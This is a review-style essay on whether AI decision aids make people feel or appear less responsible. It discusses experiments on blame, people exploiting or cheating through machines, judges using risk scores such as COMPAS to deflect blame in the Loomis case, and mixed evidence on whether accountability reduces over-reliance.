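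The experiment measured blame by others, but there is less evidence about how responsible people feel. Leib and colleagues report that in their group's earlier work, people who received advice about an ethical decision felt the same degree of shared responsibility whether the adviser was a human or an AI. Feier and colleagues cite a similar result from Strobel and Kirchkamp, who had people share responsibility with either a person or a machine for dividing money. Participants' perceived responsibility and guilt did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

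These results do not support the idea that a computer is an especially effective moral buffer. Advice may make people feel less responsible whether it comes from a computer or a colleague. Leib's group cites research by Aschauer and colleagues in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility for a decision preferred advice from humans to advice from algorithms.

### Profiting from a machine's bad decision

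Institutions that keep a person in charge usually expect that person to stop a machine's unethical decisions. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *Algorithms as partners in crime*, tested this expectation in online experiments. When people made the decisions, they behaved similarly whether a machine or another person could correct them. People who were able to correct a machine took advantage of its bad decisions instead. Krügel and colleagues conclude that it may be safer for a person to decide and a machine to correct.

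People who let an unfair but profitable decision stand are not showing automation bias, because they have not mistaken a bad decision for a good one. They may not be shifting responsibility to the machine either, since they have a reason to leave the decision alone whoever made it, and may find that easier than making it themselves. To show that the machine made people feel less responsible, researchers would have to measure that feeling as well as the behaviour.

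Research on cheating has the same limitation. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* describes experiments in which people were more likely to cheat when they delegated a task to a machine, even if they had no choice about delegating. More than 80% cheated when they set the machine a general goal, but fewer did when they had to write explicit rules.

Leib's group suggests that people can use the ambiguity of a general goal to justify cheating. Someone who tells a machine to maximise profit does not have to tell it to lie. This resembles a moral buffer, but it depends on how vaguely people can express what they want, and a vague instruction to a human assistant might serve the same purpose. A person who has to approve a recommendation has less room for ambiguity, so the effect may be weaker with decision-support systems.

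### Judges who use scores to protect themselves

A judge can use a risk score to deflect blame without feeling any less responsible. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers wanted risk scores for protection from blame rather than for their reliability. A judge with this motive follows the score because doing so is easier to defend, whether or not she thinks it is accurate.

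This protective use is not automation bias, even in the strong form Jovchevski and colleagues describe, because the judge does not give the score more authority than it deserves. She may have read the whole file and concluded that the score is wrong. Warnings about the system's errors would not help her, because she already doubts the score.

Fear of blame also affects some decisions more than others. If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a serious crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody can see that a jailed defendant would have behaved well. She can point to a low score if a release goes badly, while a high score makes release riskier for her than having no score would. Using scores as protection against blame should therefore make judges more lenient toward people with low scores and harsher toward people with high ones, even if they learn nothing from the scores. In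 court records, this would look the same as trust in the scores.

A Wisconsin case shows how hard it is to tell from a judge's stated reasons how a risk score affected a sentence. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in 2013 to fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. A commercial risk tool called COMPAS rated him high-risk. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk tools. Loomis might have received the same sentence without the score, or the score might have been the deciding factor.

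The state's supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016, reasoning that the score was only one consideration among many. It also required judges to name other factors that "independently support the sentence imposed". In a separate opinion, the chief justice wrote that courts may consider a score but may not rely on it. This distinction is hard to apply, because a judge who considers a score and changes the sentence because of it has relied on it in the ordinary sense. A judge who wants protection can also meet the requirement to name other factors by listing reasons she would not have found sufficient on their own.

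It is uncertain whether the public would accept a score as an excuse. Leib and colleagues cite studies, including research by Lima and colleagues on AI-assisted bail decisions, in which people held both humans and AI systems responsible for wrongdoing, sometimes to similar extents. But they also cite studies in which people blamed humans more than machines for harmful mistakes and immoral decisions. If people place little blame on the machine, more may fall on the judge. Feier and colleagues, however, cite studies in which observers found less fault with people who monitored an AI system than with people who worked without one.

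### Whether accountability reduces over-reliance

If people rely too much on a system because they feel less responsible, making them accountable should reduce that reliance. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that it did in a simulated flight, but other results are mixed.

*Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes a 1998 flight simulation in which holding professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots are already used to answering for their mistakes, so the experimenter's instructions may have added little. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but the researchers noticed this only when they analysed the results afterwards, and careful pilots may both feel more accountable and check more.

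Accountability seemed to help in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, an experiment in which 52 students used an automated aid to identify targets in simulated combat. Students made more errors when the aid was right 60% of the time than when it was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students whom the researchers made accountable. The result is only suggestive because each combination of reliability and accountability had about 13 students.

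The personnel-selection experiment in *Check the box!* measured participants' sense of responsibility and their checking of the AI's ratings. For each of two jobs, an AI dashboard rated ten applicants. It overrated two who lacked an essential qualification and underrated another because it failed to recognise an academic title. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' profiles.

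The researchers told one group that EU data protection law obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessments, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. This group agreed more strongly that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible, averaging 3.5 out of 5, compared with 2.6 in the control group. But records of their clicks, page visits and time spent did not show the expected increase in checking.

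People can evidently feel more responsible, and even believe they checked because of it, without checking more. But each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

The studies may disagree partly because participants had to account for different things. Skitka's students made fewer errors when they had to account for their accuracy or overall performance, while the participants who chose job applicants expected questions about their reasoning. People who expect to explain their reasoning can prepare a plausible explanation without checking whether the dashboard is correct, so they have less reason to look for mistakes than people who expect to answer for them.

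If this explanation is right, it is a problem for value-laden decisions, because a court cannot hold a judge accountable for the accuracy of a sentence. It can only ask for her reasons, as Wisconsin's supreme court did, or check whether she read the file. Accountability could also increase protective use. If colleagues and reporters will ask why a judge departed from a score, but not why she followed it, she can avoid the question by following it. An institution that wants independent judgment should therefore ask for reasons whether the judge follows the score or departs from it.

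Employees who are held accountable for a decision may lack the means to check the system's part in it. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021), in *Computer Says No*, point out that people who work with a decision-support system seldom choose it. Their employers often expect them to decide faster with it and still hold them responsible for the results. In their view, someone can be responsible for a decision only if they have the skills and knowledge to understand and question the system's part in it. Holding employees accountable without providing these may shift the blame but not lead anyone to check the system more often.

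### Whether the kind of decision matters

None of these studies both varied the kind of decision and measured whether responsibility shifted, and there may be no such experiment yet. *Blame the machine?* comes close, with an online experiment that varied whether people had to promote or dismiss staff and measured how likely they were to delegate the decision to an algorithm. But both decisions require similar judgments about employees, and a person may delegate a dismissal because it is unpleasant and still feel just as responsible for it.

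Ploug's survey of Danish adults compared loans, verdicts and diagnoses, but it shows only for which of these decisions people want a professional to have final responsibility. It does not show whether professionals who receive advice feel less responsible, or whether others blame them less.

Comparing results from separate studies is not a good substitute. In Douer and Meyer's study, students with the hard task and the stronger system kept 46% of the decision, leaving 54% to the system. Leib's judges assigned about 36% of the responsibility to an AI that had given selfish advice. These figures don't show that responsibility shifts more in factual tasks than in moral ones, because the first describes how closely students' choices matched a signal and the second is an observer's opinion about who was to blame. A student who followed every signal would have no share of the decision by the first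 measure, but an observer might still hold the student entirely responsible.

The people and their incentives also differ. The students gained by being accurate, Leib's decision-makers gained by being selfish, and a judge may gain by avoiding criticism. According to *Algorithmic sentencing* (2021), findings about people working with machines do not fully apply to judges, whose incentives, aims and ideologies seem to disrupt the usual pattern. If judges appeared to feel more responsible than factory inspectors, the cause could be their training, their public role or the presence of a defendant rather than the values involved in sentencing.

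Bail decisions would allow a fairer comparison because the same person makes both a forecast and a value judgment about the same defendant. Researchers could give advice on one at a time, then ask how responsible the person felt for each and how much observers would blame them if the decision turned out badly.
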